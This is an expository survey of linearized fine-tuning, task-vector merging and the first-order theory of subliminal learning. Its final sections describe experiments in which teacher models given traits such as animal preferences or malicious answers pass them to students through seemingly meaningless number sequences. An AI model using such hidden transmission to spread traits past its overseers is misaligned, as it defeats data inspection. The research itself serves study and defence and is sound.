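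The small model f(x) = a·b·x shows the steps. Its weights are a = 2 and b = 3, the input is x = 1, and the delta raises both weights by 0.1.

1. Multiplying b by x gives the value 3 and the change 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.
2. Multiplying the result by a gives the value 2 × 3 = 6 and the change 0.1 × 3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5.
3. Adding value and change gives the linearized output, 6.5.

Step 2 leaves out the product of the two changes, as the Taylor expansion does. The software treats every operation in a deep network the same way. Gradient descent then adjusts the delta to reduce the loss and leaves θ₀ fixed, so the gradients in the Taylor expansion never change.

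According to Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, running a linearized model takes about two to three times as long as running the ordinary network, and computing gradients for training takes roughly twice the computation and memory. The model remains slower to run after training. A developer can't avoid this by loading θ₀ + τ into the ordinary network, because τ was optimized for f_lin and the ordinary network would give different outputs.

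*Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* lists applications of the method that predate its use in merging: continual learning, in which a network learns tasks one after another, and updates that preserve privacy. For merging, *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* (2026) notes that another advantage of linearized models is that they are less sensitive to the choice of coefficients, so a developer may need less held-out data to find good ones. It also notes that linearization doubles the computation in training and in use, and that a model that can't leave the tangent space may do worse on individual tasks. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get the same low interference from ordinary networks.

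### Early tests on language models

Fine-tuning a language model might be closer to linear than fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder, as Malladi and colleagues had found for eight of their 14 tasks. They first tested whether the pretrained model's kernel could solve each task without fine-tuning. With 64 examples per label, the kernel reached 89.2 percent on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, compared with 89.7 percent for fine-tuning by gradient descent. On TREC, where the model has to identify the type of a question, the kernel reached 77.8 percent and fine-tuning 93.2. On MNLI, where the model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the kernel reached 60.4 percent and fine-tuning 68.7.

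When the researchers replaced the prompt with a new output layer, the kernel fell up to 16 points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap was only 3 with a prompt. This fits their theory, which applies only to fine-tuning with a suitable prompt. They suspect the failures come from poor prompts. For TREC, the prompt was only a colon, and for MNLI, the label words often made the sentence ungrammatical. This explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing which tasks failed.

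Their results on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, show that whether fine-tuning is linear also depends on the training settings. The kernel solved the task, so a linear solution was available, but fine-tuning with the optimizer Adam still left the linear regime. The researchers attribute this to the large learning rate, which they chose because it gave the best accuracy in their search. They say a small one could have solved the task while keeping the weights close to their starting values. Choosing settings for accuracy can therefore favour non-linear training.

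### LoRA and more recent tests

Many developers now fine-tune language models with LoRA, which adds BA, the product of two narrow matrices, to a weight matrix W. Malladi and colleagues proved that if ordinary fine-tuning by gradient descent is in the linear regime, LoRA with wide enough matrices has nearly the same kernel and is in the linear regime too. Because the result assumes that ordinary fine-tuning is in the linear regime, it can't show that LoRA is linear when ordinary fine-tuning is not.

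LoRA also has a source of non-linearity of its own. In the usual set-up B starts at zero and A at random values A₀. After training, the add-on is

BA = BA₀ + B(A − A₀)

The linearized model keeps BA₀ and drops B(A − A₀), which is a product of two changes. Even if the network were exactly linear in W, LoRA training would be non-linear in A and B unless A stayed close to A₀. Merging uses the whole product BA as the weight change, so a test of linearity in A and B is stricter than a test of linearity in the weights.

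Rahimi Afzal and colleagues measured how far LoRA training departs from its linearization, again in RoBERTa-base. They varied the strength of their distance penalty and compared the predictions of the fine-tuned and linearized models by their Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities. Without the penalty, the divergence on film reviews was 0.54, which is large for a choice between two labels. Two models differ by this much when one is certain of an answer and the other gives it a probability of 58 percent.

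With a penalty of strength 10, the weights moved 0.34 from the start instead of 2.52. The divergence fell only to 0.43, and accuracy dropped only from 91.6 to 91.2 percent. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the distance fell from 0.96 to 0.35 and the divergence from 0.21 to 0.14. A weak penalty made the film-review model slightly less linear than no penalty. The researchers conclude that the penalty brings fine-tuning closer to its linearization without much loss of accuracy, which is right for strong penalties. But the remaining gap on film reviews is too large to support the title's claim that linearization "explains" fine-tuning.

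They also offer evidence that relies less on the approximation being accurate. Before fine-tuning, they computed the kernel on 32 training examples and took its condition number, essentially the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. With the same add-ons in the same layers, the condition number was 10 for IMDb film reviews, 39 for Yelp reviews, 451 for the other film-review task and 2,320 for CoLA. Accuracy after fine-tuning fell as the condition number rose, from 89.5 percent to 88.2, 83.6 and 73.3 percent. The kernel therefore contained some information about how hard each task would be. But there were only four tasks, and when the researchers changed which layers they trained, the highest condition number did not always go with the lowest accuracy. A kernel can also indicate that a task is difficult even if training later leaves the linear regime.

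Other recent papers assume the linearity that these experiments try to measure. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) states that practical fine-tuning stays in the linear regime and derives its kernels for infinitely wide layers with random weights. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) describes the limits of the theory more carefully. The proof that the approximation holds throughout training assumes squared-error loss, infinite width and random initialization, and fine-tuning a language model usually meets none of these conditions.

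Researchers can also make language-model fine-tuning linear by design. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others. The method freezes the original weights, stores the delta separately and combines the two with one Jacobian-vector product per pass. This shows that the technique can be applied to instruction-tuned models, but it is not evidence that ordinary fine-tuning of those models is linear.

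The CLIP and language-model studies seem to disagree partly because they use different standards. By the rough single-task figures, post-hoc linearization recovered about 47 percent of the improvement from fine-tuning in ViT-B/32 and 61 percent in ViT-L/14, the largest CLIP model. On average, ViT-L/14 would have passed Malladi and colleagues' threshold of one half, but Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues count the remaining gap as a clear sign of non-linear training.

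The trend across CLIP sizes and the theory of wide networks both suggest that larger language models stay closer to their linearizations. But the main language-model measurements come from RoBERTa-base, which has only 125 million weights, so extrapolating to models with billions is risky. Developers also often train large models on far more than 64 examples per label, and longer training is more likely to move the weights out of the region where the approximation holds.

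## What produces disentanglement and how training can strengthen it

The experiments with random starting weights show that pretraining makes deltas interfere less, but not how. Researchers have since offered several explanations, and most come with a training method that should reduce interference further. A method's success is only weak evidence for the explanation behind it, because the method may work for a different reason.

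### Separate features for separate tasks

Liu and colleagues propose that a pretrained network uses different internal features for different tasks, and call this task-feature specialization. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and they treat each column of that matrix as the detector for one feature. A feature belongs to a task if changing its activation changes the network's output on that task's inputs. Under full specialization, no feature belongs to two tasks, so recognizing cars and reading digits would depend on different columns.

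This assumption implies disentanglement in a linearized network. There, task 2's delta τ₂ changes the output on an input x from task 1 by τ₂ · ∇f(x; θ₀). This inner product is a sum over columns k, and each term multiplies task 2's change to the column by the gradient of the output on x with respect to that column. If feature k does not belong to task 1, the gradient is zero. If it does not belong to task 2, the loss on task 2 does not depend on the column, so fine-tuning leaves it unchanged. No feature belongs to both tasks, so every term is zero.

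The proof relies on the linear regime twice. The inner product gives the change in output only if the network is linear in its weights, and a feature that is irrelevant to task 2 at the start must stay irrelevant throughout training. Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP does not take place in the linear regime.

Liu and colleagues then derive that columns belonging to different tasks should be perpendicular, which they can measure. The derivation assumes that normalization removes correlations between the entries of each linear layer's input. But the layer normalization in transformers rescales each input separately, which does not remove these correlations.

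In CLIP ViT-B/16, the angles between columns peaked sharply at 90 degrees, and Liu and colleagues argue that this makes specialization more likely. However, random columns would give almost the same result, because two random vectors with 768 entries, the width of this network, typically meet within about 2 degrees of a right angle. Networks with random starting weights therefore have nearly perpendicular columns too, yet merging them fails completely. Specialization remains a plausible explanation, but this measurement hardly supports it.

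### Making weight updates orthogonal

Liu and colleagues accept that real tasks often share features. For this case they propose OrthoReg, a penalty that they add to the fine-tuning loss:

λ Σₗ ‖ΔWₗᵀΔWₗ − I‖²

Here ΔWₗ is the part of the delta in layer l, I is the identity matrix, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero when the columns of every ΔWₗ are perpendicular to each other and have length 1.

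The penalty acts on the columns within one delta, so linking it to interference between two deltas requires further assumptions. Liu and colleagues first assume that the gradients on task 1's inputs all point roughly along task 1's delta, which makes interference depend on the angle between the two deltas. They then treat each task's delta as an independent random draw from the matrices with perpendicular columns. Two such draws are usually almost perpendicular to each other.

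The first assumption is implausible for a classifier. If all the gradients of an output pointed the same way, a delta would move that output in the same direction on every image, and the network could not learn to raise a label's score on some images and lower it on others. Disentanglement also does not require perpendicular deltas. In the linear model with gradients (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the deltas (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) do not interfere, even though the cosine of the angle between them is −0.6.

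The penalty nevertheless improved merging. With eight deltas added to ViT-B/32, it raised the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning from 70.3 to 73.4 percent, compared with 74.7 percent for linearized fine-tuning. In ViT-L/14 it raised accuracy from 84.1 to 88.2 percent, above the linearized model's 86.2. Training with the penalty was also faster than linearized training. Fine-tuning ViT-L/14 to classify car models took 158 minutes without the penalty, 177 with it and 281 in linearized form. Subtracting a delta to make the model forget a task still worked better with linearized fine-tuning, which left ViT-B/32 with 11.5 percent accuracy on the target task, compared with 18.6 percent for ordinary fine-tuning with the penalty.

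Normalized accuracy rose much more, from 77.6 to 93.9 percent in ViT-B/32 and from 89.2 to 100.1 percent in ViT-L/14. Liu and colleagues take the 100.1 percent figure as a sign that interference has almost disappeared. But dividing merged accuracy by normalized accuracy suggests that ViT-B/32 models with a single delta reached about 78 percent accuracy with the penalty and about 91 percent without it. Much of the rise in normalized accuracy therefore comes from weaker single-task models.

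### Fine-tuning only the attention weights

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input, and feed-forward layers, which process each part separately. Jin and colleagues looked for a part of the network where ordinary fine-tuning stays close to linear. They fine-tuned only the four weight matrices in each attention layer (query, key, value and output) and left everything else at its pretrained value. When they applied these attention-only deltas to the linearized model, accuracy fell less than it did with deltas from fine-tuning the whole network.

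They infer that attention-only deltas are disentangled because training them is nearly linear. This does not follow, since deltas from exactly linear models with random starting weights interfere badly. Still, with eight deltas added to ViT-B/32, attention-only fine-tuning reached 78.4 percent, compared with 76.3 for linearized fine-tuning and 70.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. For ViT-L/14, the figures were 87.9, 85.5 and 84.4 percent. On seven language tasks with Flan-T5-base, attention-only fine-tuning averaged 85.3 percent and linearized fine-tuning 77.8. Training took about 10 minutes instead of 41.

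One of their comparisons casts doubt on the role of attention. When they also trained the feed-forward weights and all the biases in both kinds of layer, the merged ViT-B/32 still reached 77.8 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning trains little beyond this, mainly embeddings and normalization layers, but the merged model then reached only 70.0 percent. Most of the improvement therefore can't come from freezing the feed-forward layers. Either the small remaining parts cause much of the interference, or the runs differed in some other way.

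Attention-only fine-tuning's lead over linearized fine-tuning also varies between studies. For ViT-B/32, it was 2.1 points in Jin and colleagues' experiments and 3.4 points when Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison. But in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues found attention-only fine-tuning 0.6 points behind. On six language tasks with T5-base, they measured 72.9 percent for attention-only, 75.7 for ordinary and 76.9 for linearized fine-tuning. The linearized ViT-B/32 baseline ranged from 74.7 to 78.8 percent across these studies, a wider spread than many of the improvements they report, so comparing methods within one study is safer.

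### Penalizing a delta's effect on other tasks

The condition on gradients suggests a more direct method. While training one task's delta, a developer can penalize the changes the delta makes to the network's outputs on other tasks' inputs. Yoshida and colleagues did this with images from the other tasks, which a developer may not have or be allowed to use. Porrello and colleagues replace the images with a compact summary that the data's owner can compute and share.

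The penalty is the average squared change that the delta τ, with coefficient α, makes to a linearized network's outputs on another task t:

α² τᵀGₜτ, where Gₜ is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over task t's inputs and J(x) is the Jacobian for input x

After computing Gₜ, we no longer need the inputs, but the matrix has a row and a column for every weight. For a network with 100 million weights, that is 10¹⁶ entries, far too many to store. Porrello and colleagues approximate Gₜ in four steps.

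1. They note that Gₜ is the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix of a squared-error loss. Optimization researchers use this matrix to describe how a loss curves, and they already have ways to approximate it.
2. They drop all entries that pair weights from different layers, which leaves one block for each layer.
3. They split each derivative in a block into two factors. For one output of the network, the derivative with respect to the weight from input unit i to output unit j of the layer is aᵢgⱼ. Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, and gⱼ is the derivative of the network's output with respect to unit j. Every entry of the block is therefore an average of products of the form aᵢaₖgⱼgₘ.
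4. They replace the average of these products with a product of averages. The averages of aᵢaₖ form a matrix A, and the averages of gⱼgₘ form a matrix B. The block is then approximately B ⊗ A, the Kronecker product, which multiplies a full copy of A by each entry of B.

A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has about 590,000 weights, so its block has about 350 billion entries. A and B together have about 1.2 million.

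The fourth step is accurate only if the activations and derivatives vary independently. Suppose a layer has a single weight, with a = 1 and g = 3 on one input and a = 3 and g = 1 on another. The true average of a²g² is 9. The averages of a² and g² are both 5, so the approximation gives 25, which makes the penalty on this weight almost three times too strong.

With these matrices, the loss for training the delta τ of task s is

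Lₛ(τ) + β Σₜ≠ₛ λₜ Σₗ τₗᵀ(Bₜₗ ⊗ Aₜₗ)τₗ

Here Lₛ is the ordinary loss on task s, τₗ is the part of the delta in layer l, β sets the overall strength, and λₜ weights each task by the size of its dataset. To keep the resources needed from growing with the number of tasks, Porrello and colleagues sum the A matrices and the B matrices separately over all the other tasks and use a single product for each layer. This mixes one task's activations with another's derivatives, but it lowered merged accuracy by only 0.6 points in ViT-B/32. Computing the matrices for all eight image tasks took about four minutes, with 128 images per task.

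The table gives their results for eight deltas added together, as average accuracy in percent. The pretrained models scored 48.4 (ViT-B/32) and 65.0 (ViT-L/14).

| Training method | B/32: coefficient 1 | B/32: best coefficient | L/14: coefficient 1 | L/14: best coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.0 | 73.5 | 45.3 | 84.5 |
| Attention only | 22.5 | 78.2 | 66.2 | 88.2 |
| Attention only, Kronecker penalty | 60.3 | 83.1 | 82.1 | 89.9 |
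| Linearized | 76.7 | 78.8 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| Linearized, diagonal penalty | 80.1 | 80.2 | 87.9 | 88.0 |
| Linearized, penalty using other tasks' images | 85.0 | 85.6 | 90.9 | 91.1 |
| Linearized, Kronecker penalty | 85.8 | 86.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 |

The Kronecker penalty raised the linearized ViT-B/32's merged accuracy by 7.2 points. The same rough division as before gives an accuracy of about 88 percent for models with one delta, with or without the penalty, so the gain does come from lower interference. The diagonal penalty, which keeps only the entries of Gₜ that pair a weight with itself, raised merged accuracy by 1.4 points. A delta's effect on other tasks therefore depends heavily on how changes to different weights combine.

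With the penalty, subtracting a task's delta also removed more of the model's accuracy on that task. The linearized ViT-B/32 kept 3.4 percent accuracy on the target task with the penalty and 9.3 percent without it. On the T5-base tasks, the penalty raised merged accuracy only from 76.9 to 78.7 percent, while the version with real data from the other tasks reached 81.3 percent.

These results support the condition on gradients more strongly than a correlation would, because the researchers reduced the interference term directly and merging improved. They don't explain what pretraining contributes. The method is also limited in practice because it needs the matrices for the other tasks before training starts. A developer who adds a task later can train its delta not to interfere with the old tasks, but the old deltas weren't trained to avoid interfering with the new one.

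### The delta as an accumulated gradient

Another explanation starts from the training steps that produce a delta. Suppose that fine-tuning on each task consists of one gradient step on its whole dataset. Each delta is then τₜ = −η∇Lₜ(θ₀), where η is the learning rate and Lₜ is the loss on task t. Adding the deltas with coefficient α gives

θ₀ + α Σₜ τₜ = θ₀ − αη Σₜ ∇Lₜ(θ₀)

This is exactly one step of joint training on all the tasks with learning rate αη. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes merging as approximate multitask learning.

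The equality ends at the second step, because each separately trained network computes its next gradient at different weights. Write gₜ for task t's gradient at θ₀, g for the sum of these gradients, and Hₜ for the second derivatives of task t's loss. After two steps, the merged weights differ from the jointly trained weights by

αη² Σₜ Hₜ(gₜ − αg)

plus terms of order η³. The formula that Zhou and colleagues print differs from this by a factor of −α, but the gap is of order η² either way. Their upper limit on it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps and covers only feed-forward networks. *Model Merging* (2026) likewise concludes that the approximation gets worse gradually and does not fail abruptly after the first step.

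The gap between merging and joint training comes from the same interference that the curvature penalty is meant to reduce. In a linearized network with a squared-error loss, Hₜ equals the matrix Gₜ up to a constant. When α = 1, the products of each task's matrix with its own gradient cancel out of the gap, leaving only products of one task's matrix with another task's gradient. The product of Gₜ with another task's gradient is zero exactly when that task's first step leaves the outputs on task t unchanged. Joint training can correct this interference at the next step, but separate training can't, because the interference appears only after merging.

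But matching a step of joint training does not guarantee a good result. In the linear model, the interfering deltas (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) are each a single gradient step with learning rate 1, so their sum is exactly one joint step, and that step overshoots on both tasks. The equality also holds for networks with random starting weights, so it can't explain why pretrained networks merge so much better.

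Zhou and colleagues tested their account on seven image datasets. Merging networks after one epoch, a single pass through the data, worked about as well as merging fully trained ones. Gradients from the first five epochs had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with those from the first epoch. These results are good evidence that early training largely sets a delta's direction. The experiments do not test the exact equality, because an epoch in practice contains many steps on small batches, while an epoch in the theorem is a single step.

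*Task Vector Descent* (2026) extends the expansion to small batches. To second order, the delta is −ηS + η²C, where η is the learning rate, S is the sum of the batch gradients at the starting weights, and C corrects for the movement of the weights between batches. Multiplying the delta by 0.5 halves both terms, while halving the learning rate halves the first term and quarters the second. Scaling down the delta is therefore equivalent to training with a smaller learning rate only to first order.

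### Proofs for non-linear transformers

All of these arguments use a Taylor expansion of either the network or its loss. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves results for a non-linear transformer without assuming the linear regime. The transformer has one single-head attention layer followed by a small feed-forward network. Every task has two labels, and the correct one depends on which of two opposite patterns appears in more of the input's tokens.

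They add two deltas to get θ₀ + τ₁ + λτ₂. The correlation between the tasks, ρ, is zero for unrelated tasks, positive for aligned tasks, which help each other, and negative for contradictory tasks. For unrelated or aligned tasks, they prove that the merged network solves both if λ is at least 1 − ρ plus a small constant, so more similar tasks require less of the second delta. They also prove that subtracting the second delta makes the network forget task 2 and keep task 1 if the tasks are unrelated, or if they are contradictory and λ is within a certain range.

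They tested the pattern by training networks to tell odd from even digits in coloured images. They made pairs of tasks unrelated, aligned or contradictory by changing how colour correlated with odd and even digits. The table gives accuracy in percent at the best λ.

| Relation between tasks | Adding: best λ | Adding: task 1 | Adding: task 2 | Forgetting: task 1 | Forgetting: task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
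| Unrelated | 1.4 | 91.8 | 88.4 | 95.0 | 50.3 |
| Aligned | 0.2 | 95.6 | 92.5 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| Contradictory | 0.6 | 79.5 | 62.5 | 94.2 | 5.0 |

The results fit the proofs well. Aligned tasks needed little of the second delta and were almost impossible to separate. Contradictory tasks merged badly but were easy to forget. As Li and colleagues summarize it, the condition for addition sets no upper limit on λ, but in the ordinary ViT-B/32, adding eight deltas with λ = 1 gave 32.0 percent accuracy, which is lower than adding none.

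The proofs support the conclusion from CLIP that merging can work outside the linear regime, but they differ from the other accounts on where the separation between tasks comes from. Li and colleagues derive it from the relation between the tasks' patterns in the data. However, models fine-tuned on the same eight image datasets merged well when the network was pretrained and failed completely when it was not. Pretrained early layers may turn images into features in which different tasks' patterns are nearly unrelated, which would reconcile the derivation with this result. This would be a weaker form of the specialization that Liu and colleagues propose. The proofs cannot test this idea because they cover a network with only one layer, which has no earlier layers to transform the images.

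## The first-order argument that imitation moves a student along the teacher's delta

Many different changes to a student's weights would reproduce its teacher's outputs on the public inputs, but a theorem by Cloud and colleagues limits the direction of the first gradient descent step. As restated in *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026), if teacher and student start from the same weights, a single gradient descent step by the student on any of the teacher's outputs has a non-negative inner product with the teacher's own update, so the angle between the student's step and the teacher's delta is at most 90 degrees.

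Brockers and colleagues add that every step moves the student closer to the teacher. This claim is stronger than the theorem, which covers only the first step. Even a first step in a good direction can be too long and leave the student further from the teacher.

The argument has three premises:

1. Teacher and student have a shared start, θ₀.
2. The teacher's weights are θ₀ + τ, and the delta τ is small enough for a Taylor expansion to predict how it changes the teacher's outputs.
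3. The student takes one step of plain gradient descent from θ₀, on a loss that measures how far its outputs on the public inputs are from the teacher's.

The student moves toward the teacher whatever the public inputs are, even random noise, and however the teacher acquired its delta.

### The derivation for squared error

Write f(θ) for the list of all the network's outputs on all the public inputs, and J for the Jacobian of this list at θ₀. The student minimizes

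L(θ) = ½‖f(θ) − f(θ₀ + τ)‖²

where the factor ½ only simplifies the gradient. The derivation takes four steps.

1. The student's outputs at the start are f(θ₀), so the gradient of its loss is Jᵀ(f(θ₀) − f(θ₀ + τ)).
2. The Taylor expansion gives f(θ₀ + τ) − f(θ₀) ≈ Jτ, so the gradient is approximately −JᵀJτ.
3. With learning rate η, the student's step is δ ≈ ηJᵀJτ.
4. The inner product of this step with the teacher's delta is δ · τ ≈ ητᵀJᵀJτ = η‖Jτ‖².

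A squared length cannot be negative, which proves the claim. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the same expression for the step and interpret the theorem as a statement about the neighbourhood of the shared start.

To first order, the delta changes the public outputs by Jτ. The student's step multiplies this change by Jᵀ, which turns it back into a change in weights. The sign of the inner product is certain only because the same Jacobian describes both the teacher's outputs and the student's step. If the student had a different Jacobian K, the inner product would be η(Kτ) · (Jτ), which can be negative even if both networks gave the same outputs before the teacher's training.

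The student's initial loss on the public outputs is about ½‖Jτ‖², so the inner product is 2η times that loss. To first order, if the loss is not zero, the student's update has a positive component along the teacher's delta.

Only the second step of the derivation is an approximation, and how small the delta must be for it to hold depends on the delta's direction. Take the small model f(x) = a·b·x with a = 2 and b = 3, and let x = 1 be the only public input, so that J = (3, 2). For the delta (−0.1, 0.2), the expansion predicts that the output rises by 0.1, and it rises by 0.08, from 6 to 1.9 × 3.2 = 6.08. The student raises both weights in the ratio 3 to 2, and this step has a positive inner product with the delta. For a delta ten times as large, (−1, 2), the expansion predicts a rise of 1, but the output falls to 1 × 5 = 5. The student then lowers both weights, and its step has a negative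 inner product with the delta.

### An example with two weights

Suppose a network has two weights, which start at (0, 0), and the teacher's delta is (0.2, 0.4). On the only public input, the gradient of the output is (1, 0), so the output equals the first weight. The teacher's output is 0.2 and the student's is 0.

A step with learning rate 1 takes the student to (0.2, 0). The student's distance from the teacher falls from √(0.2² + 0.4²) = 0.447 to 0.4. The inner product of the step and the delta is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which equals ‖Jτ‖².

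The second weight stays at 0 because it has no effect on the public output. The student already matches the teacher on the public input, so more steps on that input would not bring it closer to the teacher.

A teacher with the delta (0.2, −0.4) would have produced the same public output and therefore the same step. The student moves closer to both teachers by the same amount, even though they could behave in opposite ways on inputs that depend on the second weight. So the theorem guarantees that the student moves toward its teacher, but not that it moves toward that teacher more than toward others with the same public outputs.

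Whether the student gets closer also depends on the learning rate. After the step, its squared distance from the teacher is

‖τ − δ‖² = ‖τ‖² − 2η‖Jτ‖² + η²‖JᵀJτ‖²

The second term brings the student closer in proportion to η, and the third pushes it away in proportion to η². In the example, any learning rate below 2 reduces the distance. A rate of 3 takes the student to (0.6, 0), which is 0.566 from the teacher, although the step still has a positive inner product with the delta. In general, the student gets closer if Jτ is not zero and η is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ.

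### Cross-entropy and the Fisher matrix

Developers usually train language models with cross-entropy instead of squared error. With soft labels, this is equivalent to minimizing the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's next-token probabilities and the student's. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) derive the first step for this loss in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*.

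A language model computes a score, or logit, for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. At one position in a text, let J be the Jacobian of the logits, p₀ the probabilities at the shared start and p_T the teacher's probabilities.

1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the student's logits is p₀ − p_T, so the student's step is ηJᵀ(p_T − p₀).
2. The delta changes the teacher's logits by about Jτ. This changes its probabilities by about ΛJτ, where Λ = diag(p₀) − p₀p₀ᵀ and diag(p₀) is the matrix with p₀ on its diagonal.
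3. The step is therefore δ ≈ ηJᵀΛJτ = ηFτ.

The Fisher information matrix F = JᵀΛJ, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights affect the probabilities, now replaces JᵀJ. For a whole text, F is the average of this matrix over all positions. The inner product with the delta becomes ητᵀFτ. At one position, τᵀFτ is the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its starting probability. A variance can't be negative, so the conclusion is the same as for squared error.

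The variance is zero if the delta raises every logit by the same amount, because the softmax then gives the same probabilities as before. It is also small where one token already has almost all the probability. For example, if there are only two tokens and the delta raises the logit of one by 0.2, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.01 when each token starts at 50 percent, but about 0.0004 when one starts at 99 percent. For the same change in logits, the positions where the next token is most uncertain therefore contribute most to the student's step.

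*Token Utility for On-Policy Distillation via Local Trust-Region Optimization* (2026) derives the expansion of the KL divergence for a small change in the logits. When that change is Jτ, the student's initial loss is approximately ½τᵀFτ, which is again half the quantity that determines the sign.

In their main soft-label experiments, Tang and colleagues trained the student to minimize the reverse KL divergence, from its own probabilities to the teacher's. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) shows that the forward and reverse directions have the same second-order expansion when teacher and student are copies of one model with nearby weights, although they can lead to different students when the probabilities are far apart. The first step is therefore the same for both directions, up to an error of order ‖τ‖². The paper's expansion uses the Fisher matrix at the teacher's weights,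 and replacing it with the one at θ₀ adds an error of the same order.

### Sampled outputs

With hard labels, the student learns from a token y that the teacher sampled. Its step is ηJᵀ(e_y − p₀), where e_y has a 1 for the sampled token and a 0 for every other. The average of e_y over many samples is p_T, so the average step equals the soft-label step. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) likewise proves that a gradient from whole responses sampled by the teacher is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the KL divergence.

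Individual samples can still move the student away from the teacher. Suppose the public output in the two-weight example is now the difference between the logits of two tokens. Each token starts at 50 percent probability. The teacher's first weight is 0.2, so it gives the first token a probability of 55 percent. At learning rate 1, the student's first weight rises by 0.5 if the teacher samples the first token and falls by 0.5 if it samples the second.

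A student can also generate the training text itself. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a version that requires only the teacher's probability for each token the student sampled. Training then raises the student's probability for a token if the teacher's is higher, and lowers it if the teacher's is lower. The table compares the three kinds of training signal in the example.

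| What the student learns from | Change in first weight, first token | Change in first weight, second token | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's full probabilities | – | – | 0.050 |
| Tokens sampled by the teacher | +0.5 (55% of samples) | −0.5 (45% of samples) | 0.050 |
| Student's own tokens, scored by the teacher | +0.048 (50% of samples) | +0.052 (50% of samples) | 0.050 |

When the student samples the tokens, both possible steps go toward the teacher, and the same holds generally to first order. Let s be the gradient of the log-probability of the sampled token at θ₀. The step is ηws, where w is the teacher's log-probability for the token minus the student's. For a small teacher's delta τ, w ≈ s · τ, so the inner product of the step with τ is approximately η(s · τ)². This is non-negative for every token, whereas with tokens sampled by the teacher the inner product is non-negative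 only on average.

Training on more of the teacher's tokens reduces the noise. Chen and colleagues show that, for N independent tokens, the noise in the average gradient has covariance F/N. The inner product of the average step with the delta therefore has mean ητᵀFτ and standard deviation η√(τᵀFτ/N). The mean exceeds the standard deviation once N exceeds 1/τᵀFτ, which is 100 tokens in the example. With 10,000 tokens, the mean is ten times the standard deviation. Tokens in the same text are not independent, so the number required in practice may be higher or lower.

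Chen and colleagues tested the first step in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They froze all the weights and gave the teacher a trait, such as a preference for cats, by adding one fixed vector to its activations in most layers. The student started with a zero vector and learned its own from number sequences the teacher generated. The derivation applies unchanged because the vector's entries are the parameters being trained.

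With enough data, soft and hard labels gave nearly the same first step, as the averaging argument predicts. But both steps were poorly aligned with the teacher's vector. This is consistent with the theorem, because Fτ points in exactly the same direction as τ only if τ is an eigenvector of F. Otherwise, F amplifies the parts of the delta that strongly affect the public outputs and shrinks the rest.

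The signal in individual replies is also weak. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave teachers system prompts that made them either prefer owls or give malicious answers. For each of 1,000 number sequences, they measured how much more likely the prompt made the sequence and how far one training step on it moved the student toward the trait. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.05 to 0.27 across two traits and two models.

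They also sorted the sequences into ten groups by the first measure and trained one student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average and its student's movement was 0.77 to 0.85. This is consistent with a signal that is weak in each sample but visible in the average. However, each correlation comes from only ten students, and comparing group averages usually gives higher correlations than comparing individual samples.

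### Moving toward the teacher and lowering its loss

The derivation shows that the student moves toward the teacher's weights, but not that it acquires what the teacher learned. Cloud and colleagues address this by arguing that the student's step also lowers the loss on which the teacher was trained, even though the student is never trained on that loss or its data. This second conclusion requires the further premise that the delta is itself a gradient step on the teacher's loss.

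Write R for the teacher's training loss and γ for the teacher's learning rate, so that τ = −γ∇R(θ₀). To first order, the student's step δ changes R by

∇R(θ₀) · δ = −(1/γ) τ · δ ≈ −(η/γ)‖Jτ‖²

This is never positive, so the teacher's loss falls or stays the same. For cross-entropy, τᵀFτ replaces ‖Jτ‖².

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, state this conclusion in terms of the gradients of the student's matching loss and the teacher's loss at the shared start. The inner product of these gradients is ‖Jτ‖²/γ, which is never negative, so to first order a gradient step on either loss lowers the other or leaves it unchanged.

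The two-weight example shows why the further premise is necessary. Suppose the teacher's loss is half the squared distance from the weights to (0.2, 0.4). One gradient step with learning rate 1 takes the teacher to that point. When the student moves to (0.2, 0), this loss falls from 0.1 to 0.08 for the student. The first-order formula predicts a fall of 0.04, but the loss's curvature cancels half of it. A long enough step in the same direction could therefore raise the teacher's loss.

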